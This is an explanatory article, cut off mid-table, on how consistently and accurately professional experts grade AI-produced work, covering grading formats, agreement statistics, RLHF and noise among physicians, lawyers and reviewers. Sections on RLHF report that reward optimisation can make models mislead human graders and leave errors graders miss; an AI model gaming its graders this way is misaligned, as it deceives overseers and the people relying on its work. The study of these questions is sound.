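# How Reliable Are Domain Experts as Judges of AI-Produced Work?

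## What does an expert's verdict on AI work measure?

In expert grading, people with professional experience in a field judge an AI system's work in that field. A physician reads a care plan, a lawyer a legal memo, or an engineer a design, and each gives a score, a preference, or a decision to approve the work. Companies and researchers use these verdicts to compare AI systems and to train them. They also judge cheaper measures, such as automatic scores, by how well those measures agree with the experts. An error in the experts' verdicts therefore spreads to every measure tuned to match them.

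Some AI output can be checked without an expert. A computer can run a program against a set of tests or compare a multiple-choice answer with the key. Most professional work can't be checked this way. *Grading Open-Text Legal Answers, from Law School Exams to Trustworthy Rubric Judges* (Nagl, 2026) calls an answer open-text when it is free prose and no key could list every acceptable version. Legal memos and care plans are open-text because two competent people would write them differently and both could be right.

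Substitutes for expert judgment have done poorly. Word-overlap measures compare an AI text with a reference text written by a person. Nagl reports that one such measure, ROUGE, correlated with experts' scores of legal summaries at only 0.13 to 0.21, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Multiple-choice tests can miss the skill in question. In another study that Nagl cites, help from GPT-4 raised law students' results by 29 percentile points on multiple-choice questions but not at all on essays. Real outcomes also mislead. Yang, Chen and colleagues point out in *JudgmentBench* (2026), a study of how lawyers grade AI work, that a strong brief can lose because the facts are bad or the judge is unsympathetic.

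So the designers of benchmarks, the standard sets of test tasks, go back to professionals. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, had experts from 44 occupations compare finished pieces of work without labels showing who or what had made them. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of grading methods, describes benchmarks in medicine, law and finance whose designers had experts write the criteria without any use of language models.

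Much of what people believe about expert graders comes from studies of other graders: crowd workers hired online for small tasks, students, ordinary chatbot users, or AI graders (language models that grade in a person's place). Whether a finding about crowd workers also holds for physicians is an open question in each case.

### Three ways to ask for a verdict

In an invented case, a bakery wants to leave its shop before the lease runs out, and an AI system drafts two memos on how to do it. The main text of the lease requires three months' notice, but an amendment at the back of the file raised this to six. Memo A is tidy and easy to read, but it gives the notice period as three months. Memo B is clumsy and leaves out where to send the notice, but it gives the correct notice period of six months.

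In a pairwise comparison, a lawyer reads two memos and picks the better one, or calls a tie. The lawyer doesn't need a rating scale or a list of criteria, and many such choices can be combined to rank AI systems. But the result is only relative, so it doesn't show whether the preferred memo is fit to send. If both memos had the notice period wrong, one of them could still win.

A rubric is a written list of criteria, each with points attached. *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal tasks, averages about 19 criteria per task. Each is a concrete requirement to satisfy or avoid, worth between −10 and 10 points. For the bakery, a short rubric might give two points for finding the clause that allows early exit, three for the right notice period, two for the address for the notice, two for a warning to pay any overdue rent first, and one for plain language. If both memos include the rent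 warning, Memo A loses three points for the notice period, and Memo B loses two for the address and one for its prose. Both score seven out of ten, but only one of them would leave the bakery bound to a lease it thought it had ended.

The rubric has a large advantage here. If its author wrote "six months" into the criterion, the grader only has to look for those words and does not need to find the amendment. The rubric's author then does much of the checking instead of the grader, and may get it wrong.

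In the remaining format, accept or reject, the lawyer decides whether the memo may go to the client. This is closest to how professionals sign off a junior colleague's work. It also forces the lawyer to decide whether the wrong notice period is reason enough to reject the memo, which a points total can obscure. But it loses the most information, because a barely passable memo and an excellent one get the same verdict.

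Yang and colleagues tested rubric scoring against pairwise comparison on 30 legal tasks. An AI model wrote answers to each task at three intended levels of quality, and 51 practising lawyers graded them, using a rubric on some tasks and pairwise comparison on others. When the lawyers' judgments were pooled for each task, the ranking from pairwise comparisons followed the intended order closely (a rank correlation of 0.91), while the ranking from rubric scores barely followed it (0.15). The median time was under two minutes for a comparison and nearly five minutes for a rubric score.

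Single comparisons were far weaker than the pooled figure suggests. The lawyers chose the answer intended to be better 67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The better answers also tended to be longer, so a preference for length may explain some of their success. About three quarters of the time, answers from two different quality levels received the same points on a given rubric criterion. The criteria may not have covered whatever separated the levels, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that better rubrics might have done better.

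Nagl still favours rubrics for exams, because a bare preference doesn't give the candidate reasons or a grade that is independent of the other scripts. Both positions seem right for their own purpose. Preferences without reasons are enough to rank two AI systems, but a ranking is little help to someone deciding whether to send the bakery's memo.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Reliability is the degree to which repeated grading of the same work gives the same result, whether the second grader is a colleague or the same person a month later. Validity is the degree to which the grade tracks the quality one wants to measure. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, take from the social sciences a simple way to keep the two apart: random error is a problem of reliability, systematic error a problem of validity. In a rough formula,

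verdict = quality + shared bias + individual error.

Individual errors vary between graders and make them disagree, but a bias they all share pushes their verdicts the same way, so it can't be detected from how often they agree.

Suppose three lawyers grade the bakery's memos without opening the amendment. All three prefer Memo A, give it ten out of ten on a rubric whose only criterion is "the correct notice period", and would send it to the client. They agree perfectly in every format, and every verdict is wrong. Now suppose three other lawyers read the amendment and all reject Memo A, but disagree about whether Memo B's prose is good enough to send. They serve the bakery better than the first group, even though they agree less.

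Yang and colleagues note that graders who agree closely may be responding to the same surface cues, which are only loosely connected to quality. High agreement rules out much random error, which matters because grades that are mostly noise can't measure anything, but it isn't evidence against a shared mistake.

Validity also depends on how people use the grade. The American Educational Research Association's *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014) apply the term to a particular interpretation of a score for a particular use, and reject the unqualified phrase "the validity of the test." Even if lawyers' preferences are a valid basis for judging which of two systems writes clearer memos, they could be a poor basis for concluding that either system's memos are safe to rely on.

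Researchers can check the validity of experts' grades without an answer key by comparing them with an outside indicator of quality, such as who won the case, though this has the problem already described. They can also deliberately create work of different quality and see whether graders detect the differences, as Yang and colleagues did. This second method is only as good as the way the differences are created. Yang and colleagues instructed the model to be more or less thorough, precise, nuanced and so on, but real memos may differ in other ways, such as by one wrong number in otherwise identical text.

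### The four outcomes of an accept-or-reject check

A grader can accept correct work, reject correct work, accept wrong work, or reject wrong work. The table gives invented counts of each outcome for 100 memos, 80 of which are correct.

| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memo is correct | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Memo is wrong | 8 | 12 | 20 |

The false approval rate, which papers often call the false positive rate, is the share of wrong outputs that graders accept as correct. Here it is 8 out of 20, or 40%, and it measures how good the lawyers are at catching errors. It is easy to confuse with the share of accepted memos that are wrong, which is 8 out of 84, or just under 10%. A client who receives an accepted memo cares about this second rate.

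Overall accuracy doesn't show this difference. These graders reach the right verdict on 88 memos of 100, but a grader who accepted everything unread would get 80 right. Accuracy also rises when the AI system improves, even if the graders don't. If only 5 memos in 100 were wrong and the graders' error rates stayed the same, their accuracy would rise to about 93%, though they would still pass two of every five wrong memos.

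Researchers can compute a false approval rate only if they know which outputs are wrong without asking the graders under test. For this reason, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses programming problems with an average of 34 tests each, and questions about long passages, with answers that three to five people had settled without a time limit. Legal memos and care plans seldom come with such tests or settled answers. The rate is therefore easiest to measure where experts are least needed, and elsewhere researchers have to plant errors themselves or pay for a much slower second review.

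### From verdicts to training

Human verdicts also shape AI systems through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic method in three steps.

1. Developers train a language model to follow instructions.
2. People compare pairs of the model's answers, and developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer.
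3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The reward model gives each answer a single number, r. In the usual set-up, which goes by the name of the Bradley–Terry model, the predicted chance that a person prefers Memo A to Memo B depends only on the difference between their two numbers:

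P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a one-point lead raises that chance to about 73%. Developers fit the reward model by choosing scores that make the preferences people expressed as likely as possible. In the last step, when they train the language model to earn high scores, they usually subtract a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point. This limits how much training can change the model to raise its score.

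Nothing in this procedure checks whether the memos are right about the lease. Lambert makes the general point that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives offered, and all of them may be incorrect. If most lawyers prefer Memo A, the reward model learns to score similar memos highly. RLHF is now one part of a longer training process, and developers can often reward mathematics and code answers that pass an automatic check instead. For work without such a check, they still depend on somebody's opinion, expressed through pairwise preferences or a rubric that an AI grader applies.

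### Quality, verdict and imitation

The bakery wants to get out of its lease without owing extra rent, and that outcome is the quality wanted. A lawyer's opinion of the memo is the expert's verdict. A reward model or AI grader then predicts that opinion for a fraction of the cost, and its output can be called the imitation score. Wen and colleagues use the same three layers in their study of whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. They add that researchers usually establish the quality wanted by asking experts again, this time several of them and without a time limit, so the first layer is often just a more careful version of the second.

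An expert's verdict can differ from the actual quality of the work, and an AI grader that imitates the expert can differ from the verdict. Most research on automatic grading measures only how closely the AI grader matches the expert, because both sets of verdicts are easy to collect. An AI grader that exactly reproduced the verdicts of the three careless lawyers would get full marks on such a test.

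Researchers commonly call the human verdict the "gold standard", or its results "gold labels". Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, applied the term to a model. Human comparisons were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used one large reward model in place of the humans and called it the gold model. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, and they trained smaller proxy models on up to 90,000 of these, keeping the rest for testing. As they optimised a language model against a proxy, the gold score first rose and then fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines this overoptimisation as the regime in which a higher proxy reward means a lower true reward. The experiment clearly shows how a proxy diverges from the judge it imitates, but it can't reveal faults in that judge, because the gold model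 was correct by definition.

Nobody has that guarantee with real graders. Chehbouni and colleagues object that researchers validate AI graders against human judgments that may themselves be invalid, often because the instructions were vague or the criteria undefined. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), one group of crowd workers marked specific errors in AI-written texts, and a separate group rated the same texts for overall quality. Refusing to do the task lowered the overall rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Lawyers might well penalize a false statement about a lease more severely than these crowd workers would, but treating their verdict as a gold standard assumes that they do, and that they notice the false statement in the first place.

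An expert's verdict can differ from the quality it is meant to measure for four reasons. The first is random noise, as when a tired lawyer rejects a memo they would have accepted that morning. The second is shared bias, which is harder to see. If the whole profession is too fond of tidy memos, its members will all overrate them, and asking more lawyers won't help. Third, graders can miss errors because finding them takes work, such as opening the amendment at the back of the file. Fourth, the work may be optimised to please the grader. Training a system on lawyers' approval pushes it towards whatever wins approval, so the errors left in its memos may be disproportionately the ones that lawyers don't catch.

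## How often do professional graders agree with one another?

In GDPval, the benchmark that Patwardhan and colleagues built at OpenAI, three professionals separately graded each piece of AI work, so the results show how often they agreed. The public part has 220 tasks, five for each occupation. Each task consists of a request and up to 17 reference files, and tasks across the full benchmark take a professional seven hours on average. A grader from the same occupation read the request and the files, then ranked two or more deliverables (finished pieces of work such as a report, spreadsheet or design) without knowing which came from a human professional. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The researchers collected three deliverables per task from each AI model, so with three graders for each deliverable, every model had nine comparisons per task, or 1,980 in total.

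Graders could still sometimes have guessed a deliverable's origin. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, that Claude often wrote in the first person, and that Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. If two graders recognised the AI's work and marked it down for that, their agreement would have little to do with quality.

To measure agreement, the researchers turned each verdict into a number, H. It is 1 if the grader preferred the AI deliverable, 0 if the grader preferred the human one, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders is then

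agreement = average of (1 − |H1 − H2|).

A pair of graders scores 1 if their verdicts are identical, 0 if they are opposite, and a half if one grader calls a tie and the other has a preference. If two of three graders prefer the AI's spreadsheet and the third prefers the human's, the three pairs score 1, 0 and 0, so agreement is one third. Average agreement across the benchmark was 70.8%, excluding 12 tasks that the automated grader had trouble with.

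If we ignore ties, three graders either all agree, for an agreement score of 1, or split two to one, for a score of a third. An average of 70.8% would then mean that they were unanimous on about 56% of the deliverables and split on the other 44%. Three people tossing coins would be unanimous 25% of the time. So these professionals clearly responded to something in the work, but on a large minority of tasks the winner depended on who did the grading.

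If every comparison had a correct answer and graders erred independently, each grader would have to be right about 82% of the time for them to agree this often. If they share a bias, their accuracy could be lower.

### How much agreement comes from guessing?

Graders would agree some of the time even if they guessed without opening the files. Suppose AI deliverables win 40% of verdicts, tie 15% and lose 45%, though the real shares differ from model to model. Two graders who guess at these rates will give opposite verdicts 36% of the time (2 × 0.40 × 0.45), which scores 0. Exactly one of them will call a tie 25.5% of the time (2 × 0.15 × 0.85), which scores a half. Their expected agreement is 1 − 0.36 − 0.1275, or about 51%.

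Chance-corrected agreement measures how far the graders got from that baseline towards perfect agreement:

(observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.708 − 0.5125) / (1 − 0.5125) ≈ 0.40.

Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha both measure agreement relative to chance. A value of 1 means that the graders always agreed, 0 means that they agreed no more often than guessing would produce, and a negative value means that they agreed less often than that. Alpha is usually written as 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, but its values are read the same way. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a guide to choosing between the two, kappa is valid only for one fixed pair of graders, while alpha also works with larger panels, missing ratings and changing numbers of graders.

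Patwardhan and colleagues did not report a chance-corrected figure. They write that the existing coefficients are "less directly applicable" because their scores are ordinal, with a tie lying between a loss and a win. That is a fair objection to unweighted kappa, which treats a win against a tie as a complete disagreement, but a weak one to weighted kappa, which is designed for ordered scores. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) uses a weighted kappa so that 0 and 0.5 count as closer than 0 and 1. The 0.40 above is in effect a weighted coefficient too, calculated with assumed shares instead of the real ones.

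*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) gives the conventional thresholds for alpha as above 0.667 for tentative conclusions and above 0.80 for strong ones. GDPval's graders, at 0.40, fall well short of both. But these thresholds don't depend on how the verdicts will be used. A win rate averaged over 1,980 comparisons can be stable even when individual comparisons are not, while a manager who asks one expert about one report doesn't have the benefit of averaging.

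The agreement expected from guessing also depends on the model. Patwardhan and colleagues found that agreement was highest for the less capable models. They explain that graders can more easily tell such work from the human's and seldom prefer it. Some of that increase would appear even if the graders judged no better. If a weak model wins 15% of verdicts, ties 10% and loses 75%, guessing at those rates would produce about 69% agreement. Correcting an observed agreement of 80% for chance would then give about 0.37, slightly below the 0.40 for the evenly matched case.

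This makes raw agreement a poor way to compare graders across generations of models. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the 2025 paper, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. When a model is near parity with human professionals, the baseline is close to its minimum, so raw agreement should be lower than for a weak model even if the experts grade equally well. Raw agreement would rise again if a later model beat the professionals nearly every time.

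### When nearly everything passes

Correcting for chance causes its own problem when almost all the work gets the same verdict. In an invented example, two graders check 100 items and each fails four.

| | Grader 2 passes | Grader 2 fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 passes | 92 | 4 | 96 |
| Grader 1 fails | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 96 | 4 | 100 |

The two graders agree on 92 of 100 items. But each passes 96% of the work, so two people passing items at random at that rate would both pass an item 92.16% of the time and both fail it 0.16% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 92.32%, slightly above the graders' 92%. Kappa is (0.92 − 0.9232) / (1 − 0.9232), or about −0.04. If the graders had still disagreed on eight items but each had passed half of the work, kappa would have been 0.84.

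Statisticians call this the kappa paradox and have devised alternatives to kappa. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), for which ten physicians graded answers, reports kappa together with a prevalence-adjusted version that equals twice the raw agreement minus one. Another alternative, Gwet's AC1, uses an estimate of chance agreement that shrinks as verdicts concentrate in one category. For the hundred pairs of verdicts in the table above, kappa is −0.04, the prevalence-adjusted version is 0.84, and AC1 is 0.91.

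Which of these figures to trust depends on the purpose. Either grader would do for estimating what share of the work passes, since both would report 96%. But their disagreement is worrying for anyone who wants to find the faulty items, because they failed eight items between them and none in common. For that purpose, the near-zero kappa is a fair description of their agreement rather than a paradox.

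In *From Judgments to Issues* (July 2026), Piccioli, Santin and colleagues used an AI model to break Italian tax-court judgments into separate legal issues, each with a summary, the relevant facts, the judge's reasoning and the outcome. Two experts with doctorates in tax law independently scored 28 of these issues on several scales from 1 to 5, and they gave almost everything a 4 or a 5. On the form of the summaries, which covers readability and legal terminology, they gave identical scores 78.6% of the time and were never more than one point apart. Cohen's kappa for those scores was −0.11, while Gwet's AC2, the version of his coefficient for ordered scores, was 0.98. AC2 was at least 0.93 on every scale.

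The experts gave identical scores least often (64.3%) on whether the AI had framed an issue too broadly or too narrowly, yet kappa for that scale was 0.40 or 0.48, depending on the weighting, which was higher than for most of the other scales. Scores on that scale varied more, so less agreement was expected by chance. On the outcome scale, both experts gave every issue a 5, so kappa could not be calculated.

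Piccioli and colleagues have good reason to prefer AC2 for these data, because changing a couple of scores in a sample of 28 can turn kappa from positive to negative. But AC2 penalizes small disagreements very lightly here. With the quadratic weights that they used, a one-point gap on a five-point scale counts as only a sixteenth of a full disagreement. If one grader gave every summary a 4 and the other gave every summary a 5, they would never give the same score but would still reach an AC2 of about 0.88. The high values therefore show that both experts liked nearly all of the AI's output. They are almost no evidence that the two would have objected to the same bad summary, since there were so few bad ones.

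In an earlier and more informative step of the same study, two experts each read 20 judgments and listed the legal issues the court had decided, before seeing the AI's list. One expert listed 47 issues and the other listed 37, all of which were also on the longer list. They differed on the other ten even though they had written the guidelines together and worked through 20 other judgments beforehand. They agreed more closely on which sources a court had relied on than on how to divide up a judgment. When they listed the legal sources relevant to a given issue, one had 67 citations and the other 69, with 66 in common.

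### Two out of three

Instead of calculating coefficients, some researchers count how often at least two of three experts gave the same answer. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) uses this measure. Its experts appraised published papers by human scientists, and their answers then served as the standard for several AI models. The 24 papers dealt with whether a virus resembling one that causes mammary tumours in mice also causes breast cancer in people. Three specialists answered questions about each paper, for instance whether its sample was large enough. They came from a group of seven in fields such as oncology, pathology and virology.

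On the multiple-choice questions, at least two of the three graders agreed in 310 of 336 cases (92%). Krippendorff's alpha for the same answers was 0.34. The researchers concluded that alpha was too sensitive to a single differing answer in such small groups, and designed their own measures of agreement.

Their complaint about alpha is understandable, but the 92% is much less impressive than it looks. On a yes-or-no question, at least two of any three graders must agree, so the figure would be 100% even if they tossed coins. With three possible answers and graders guessing evenly, at least two would match 78% of the time. If they guessed the three answers at rates of 70%, 20% and 10%, at least two would match about 92% of the time.

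The specialists agreed more often than they would have by guessing. All three gave the same answer to at least half of the questions, while guessing at the rates just described would make them unanimous on about 35%. This is why alpha was above zero. The count of two-to-one majorities doesn't show this difference because unanimous and divided panels count the same.

It also shows little about how serious a disagreement was. In 26 cases all three specialists chose different answers, mostly because their interpretations differed. In four cases, however, the specialists directly contradicted each other. For example, one concluded that the findings supported the virus as a cause of cancer, and another that the findings refuted it. On questions where experts could tick several reasons, some ticked "appropriate methodology" for a paper while others ticked "inappropriate methodology". The researchers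 thought this question type had confused people and did not use those answers to assess the AI models. Across all the questions with fixed options, including these and the rating scales, at least two answers matched in 83% of cases.

### The same experts on different questions

A single agreement figure for a whole study can hide large differences in how much the experts agreed on each thing they judged. Four studies from 2026 show this in counselling, radiology, law and finance.

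Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, had two clinically trained raters from a university counselling programme score 60 AI replies to people who had described their troubles on Reddit. The raters judged how much each reply comforted the person, offered another way of seeing the situation, and endorsed the person's own view of events, for instance by agreeing about who was to blame. For *MedTutor* (2026), two board-certified radiologists rated AI-generated teaching material. Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, gave three trained examiners the same 15 answers from a mock Thai bar exam with human and AI candidates, along with the official grading rules and model answers. Lau, Dücker and colleagues (2026), in *BankerToolBench*, compared how investment bankers applied pass-or-fail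 criteria to AI-made financial models, slide decks and reports.

| Study | What the experts judged | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Chi and colleagues | Comfort | 0.80 |
| | Another way of seeing the situation | 0.69 |
| | Endorsement of the person's view | 0.40 |
| *MedTutor* | Textbook summaries from one AI model | 0.66 |
| | Relevance of the papers it retrieved | 0.49 |
| | Quality of multiple-choice questions | 0.05 |
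| Akarajaradwong and colleagues | Ten answers where the grading rules were explicit | 0.75 |
| | Five answers to a question where the rules left a gap | −0.34 |
| Lau and colleagues | Single rubric criteria | 0.69 to 0.82 |

The studies used different coefficients, so comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons between studies. In each of the first three, the graders stayed the same and only the question or the material changed. The two radiologists who agreed fairly well about summaries agreed barely more than chance would predict about whether an exam question was good, so it would make no sense to call them reliable or unreliable graders in general.

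In the counselling study, the raters agreed least on endorsement, which may be the judgment that matters most for safety. A reply that comforts someone while confirming a distorted view of a quarrel could make things worse, although Chi and colleagues did not measure what happened to anyone afterwards. The sample was small, and the 95% intervals for kappa are wide, running from 0.04 to 0.64 for endorsement and from 0.58 to 0.90 for comfort. The researchers also picked replies to cover the full range of endorsement. Kappa could well be lower in an ordinary batch, where fewer replies endorse strongly.

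Untrained raters agreed with one another much less than the trained raters did. Chi and colleagues asked 94 American adults to rate the replies on a simplified version of the scales. Their agreement, on a related coefficient, was 0.29 for comfort, 0.27 for offering another way of seeing the situation and 0.08 for endorsement. A majority of them noticed 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both trained raters had marked. They also found friend-like and therapist-like replies about equally helpful, although the friend-like replies endorsed more. Estimating the trained raters' reliability from the lay raters' agreement would have given far too low a figure, but the right order of difficulty.

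The Thai examiners' overall alpha was 0.36, close to the cancer specialists' 0.34. The examiners largely agreed on ten of the 15 answers but disagreed sharply on the other five, which all responded to the same question. On those five, one examiner gave 1 or 2 points out of 10 where the other two gave between 6 and 8. Alpha for that question was negative, which means that scores for the same answer were further apart than scores paired at random.

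The bankers were the most consistent graders in the table, giving the same pass-or-fail verdict on 84.6% of criteria. Even the best AI model failed nearly half of the criteria, so guessing would produce agreement of only about 50%, and kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, stays high. If the graders had passed 92% of the criteria, the same 84.6% agreement would have given a kappa slightly below zero.

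The bankers also had narrower questions to answer, which helped them agree. A BankerToolBench rubric has about 150 criteria on average, which several bankers had settled in advance, while GDPval's graders had to weigh everything at once and say which deliverable was better. Bankers who agree on whether a spreadsheet meets each criterion may still disagree on whether to send it to a client.

Pooling many questions can also inflate a coefficient. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* reports an average weighted kappa of 0.59 between pairs of human annotators across all the dimensions they scored, which is higher than the average of the values for each dimension. If an AI system writes fluently but reasons poorly, annotators will tend to score it high on fluency and low on reasoning. The pooled coefficient counts this shared pattern as agreement, even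 if the annotators disagree about which of two answers is better reasoned.

### Experts judging human work

Low agreement might be specific to AI output, which is new to most professionals. Peer review provides a comparison, since experienced researchers have long judged one another's papers. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees.

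Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisited the first experiment, which they had run as the conference's programme chairs in 2014. Each of the two committees assigned every paper at least three reviewers and a more senior area chair. Before seeing the results, Cortes predicted that the committees would disagree on 25% of the papers, and Lawrence predicted 20%. Of the 166 papers that completed the process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or about 26%.

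The committees agreed less on which papers to accept. One accepted 43 papers and the other accepted 44, but only 22 were on both lists, so about half of the accepted papers would have changed with a different committee. The sample of accepted papers is small, and Cortes and Lawrence estimate that a second committee would accept between 38% and 64% of the papers accepted by the first. Because most papers are rejected, two committees accepting papers at random at these rates would agree 61% of the time. The observed agreement was 74%, which makes kappa about 0.33.

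The 2021 repeat was larger and had similar results. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%, compared with about 35% expected from random decisions. That corresponds to a kappa of about 0.34, and again roughly half of the accepted papers would have changed if the review had been repeated.

So whole committees of researchers, judging human work in their own field, had slightly lower agreement than the 0.40 estimated for individual GDPval graders. The comparison is rough because a conference must choose among many decent papers, which is harder than choosing between two deliverables when one is clearly broken. Still, it gives no reason to think that professionals are unusually inconsistent when they judge AI work.

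Cortes and Lawrence also estimated where the disagreement came from. They split each score into a part shared by all reviewers of the paper, a constant for how generous the reviewer was, and a remainder specific to that reviewer and paper. After they removed the generosity constant, the shared part and the remainder had almost equal variances (1.28 and 1.27), so about half of the remaining variation in scores reflected individual opinion. They call the shared part objective quality, but the model can't separate quality from a prejudice that every reviewer holds, since both raise or lower all of a paper's scores together.

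They argue that if some errors are unavoidable, variation among reviewers is useful because it may prevent them from consistently rejecting the same kind of paper. They therefore do not conclude that a conference should eliminate disagreement.

Seven years after the conference, Cortes and Lawrence also compared the reviewers' scores with the papers' citations. Among 414 accepted papers, the scores had essentially no correlation with citations (0.05). Among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, those with higher scores tended to have more citations. Citations are a crude measure of merit, and a correlation is harder to detect among accepted papers because their scores cover a narrower range. With those reservations, Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. If expert graders of AI work have the same weakness, their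 judgments will become less reliable as the systems improve, because more of their comparisons will be between two good pieces of work.

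## Why do competent graders disagree, and does adding graders help?

Two lawyers who know the bakery's lease equally well can still grade memos about it differently. One may be stricter in general, they may care about different things, or one may be tired. *Noise*, a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, calls these three kinds of unwanted variation level noise, pattern noise and occasion noise. It cites a study of criminal judges in which the average sentence was seven years, but two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years on average.

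Level noise is a difference between graders' averages. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health. After practising together for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists scored the replies on eight five-point scales. One psychiatrist's scores averaged 4.19 and another's averaged 3.64.

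Pattern noise arises when graders respond differently to particular pieces of work, regardless of their average scores. One of the psychiatrists asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Another worried that a safe but cold reply would make the person close the chat. The second psychiatrist would score a cold, safe reply lower than the first would, but might score a warm, slightly risky one higher.

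Occasion noise is a change in one grader's verdict on the same work at different times. In *Clinical Large Language Model Evaluation by Expert Review (CLEVER)* (2025), expert raters graded the same AI output over several rounds. One rater often changed their mind about whether it was factual, while all the raters were more consistent about whether it was concise. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites a study in which pathologists re-examined biopsies they had diagnosed months earlier. They repeated their own diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers but only 53% of benign samples with atypia, a borderline category of abnormal-looking cells.

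All of this noise belongs to the "individual error" in the formula verdict = quality + shared bias + individual error. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, a commentary on the book for cancer doctors, give the arithmetic:

error² = bias² + noise², where noise² = level noise² + pattern noise².

Pattern noise here includes occasion noise. Because the terms are squared, the largest one dominates. If level noise is one point and pattern noise is two, total noise is about 2.2 points, and making every grader equally strict would reduce it only to 2. Comparing deliverables in pairs removes most level noise without that effort, because a strict grader is strict about both.

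### Noise among HealthBench's physicians

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a benchmark of AI answers to health questions. Physicians judged whether some of the answers met each of 34 criteria, such as asking for missing information and referring emergencies. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, reanalysed 60,896 of these verdicts by 186 physicians. The verdicts covered 29,511 combinations of a conversation, an answer and a criterion, 94% of which had exactly two graders. The graders disagreed on 22.5% of the combinations.

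The physicians marked 77% of criteria as met. Two people guessing at that rate would disagree 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35.4% of the time, so

chance-corrected agreement = 1 − 0.225 / 0.354 ≈ 0.365.

At roughly 0.37, the physicians were about as consistent as GDPval's graders, for whom the estimate was 0.40.

Borgohain and Mariathas then used a statistical model to estimate where the variation in verdicts came from. In the model, each verdict depends on how lenient the physician is, how easy the criterion is to meet, and a remainder. The physician accounted for 2.4% of the variance, the criterion for 15.8% and the remainder for 81.8%. Level noise was therefore small. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

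They interpret the whole remainder as pattern noise and occasion noise, which overstates the noise. Suppose the criterion is "tells the user to call an ambulance", and one answer does this while another doesn't. Every physician passes the first answer and fails the second. The physicians agree, and their verdicts vary only because the answers differ. The model accounts for the physician and the criterion but not for the answer, so this variation ends up in the remainder.

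The agreement figure can roughly separate the two. Two physicians grading the same case share only the case and the criterion, so the correlation between their verdicts, about 0.365, is the fraction of variance that the case and criterion together explain. Subtracting the criterion's 15.8% leaves about 21% for differences between cases that physicians agree on.

| Source of variation in verdicts | Model without a case term | With cases separated |
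|---|---|---|
| Physician's general leniency | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 15.8% | 15.8% |
| Differences between cases that graders agree on | in the remainder | about 21% |
| Pattern and occasion noise | in the remainder | about 61% |
| Remainder | 81.8% | none |

Noise is still the largest part of the variation, but it is closer to three fifths than four fifths. The 21% doesn't reflect quality alone, because it also includes any bias the physicians share.

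Some of the noise seems to arise because each physician consistently interprets the same written requirement in their own way. When Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for how each physician applies each criterion, it accounted for about half of the share previously attributed to the criterion. Including this term would change individual rows of the table, but total noise would stay at about 63%, because that figure depends only on how often the graders agree.

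Nobody knows how much of the rest is occasion noise, because no physician graded the same case twice. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest it could be 20 to 40% of the remainder, based on the pathologists' 53%. That estimate is little more than a guess, because the 53% comes from the most ambiguous biopsies and much of the remainder isn't noise at all. If occasion noise is large, a physician could improve a verdict by looking at the case again a week later. Correcting for the physician's standing habits would still require a different grader.

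### Which cases divide graders?

Most of the obvious explanations for disagreement failed. Borgohain and Mariathas compared 300 pairs of medical specialties and found no reliable difference in disagreement rates within any pair. Physicians who graded cases in their own specialty disagreed about as often as others, though that test was weak because the researchers had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician graded. Simple features such as answer length and the criterion's wording predicted which cases were disputed only slightly better than chance.

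Missing information was a better predictor of disagreement. Physicians had separately labelled some of HealthBench's conversations by whether they contained uncertainty, and of what kind. Some uncertainty could be resolved with one more question, as when a parent asks how much medicine to give a child without mentioning the child's weight. Other questions remain uncertain even with all the facts, because medicine has no settled answer.

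| Type of conversation | Cases with disagreement | Odds ratio |
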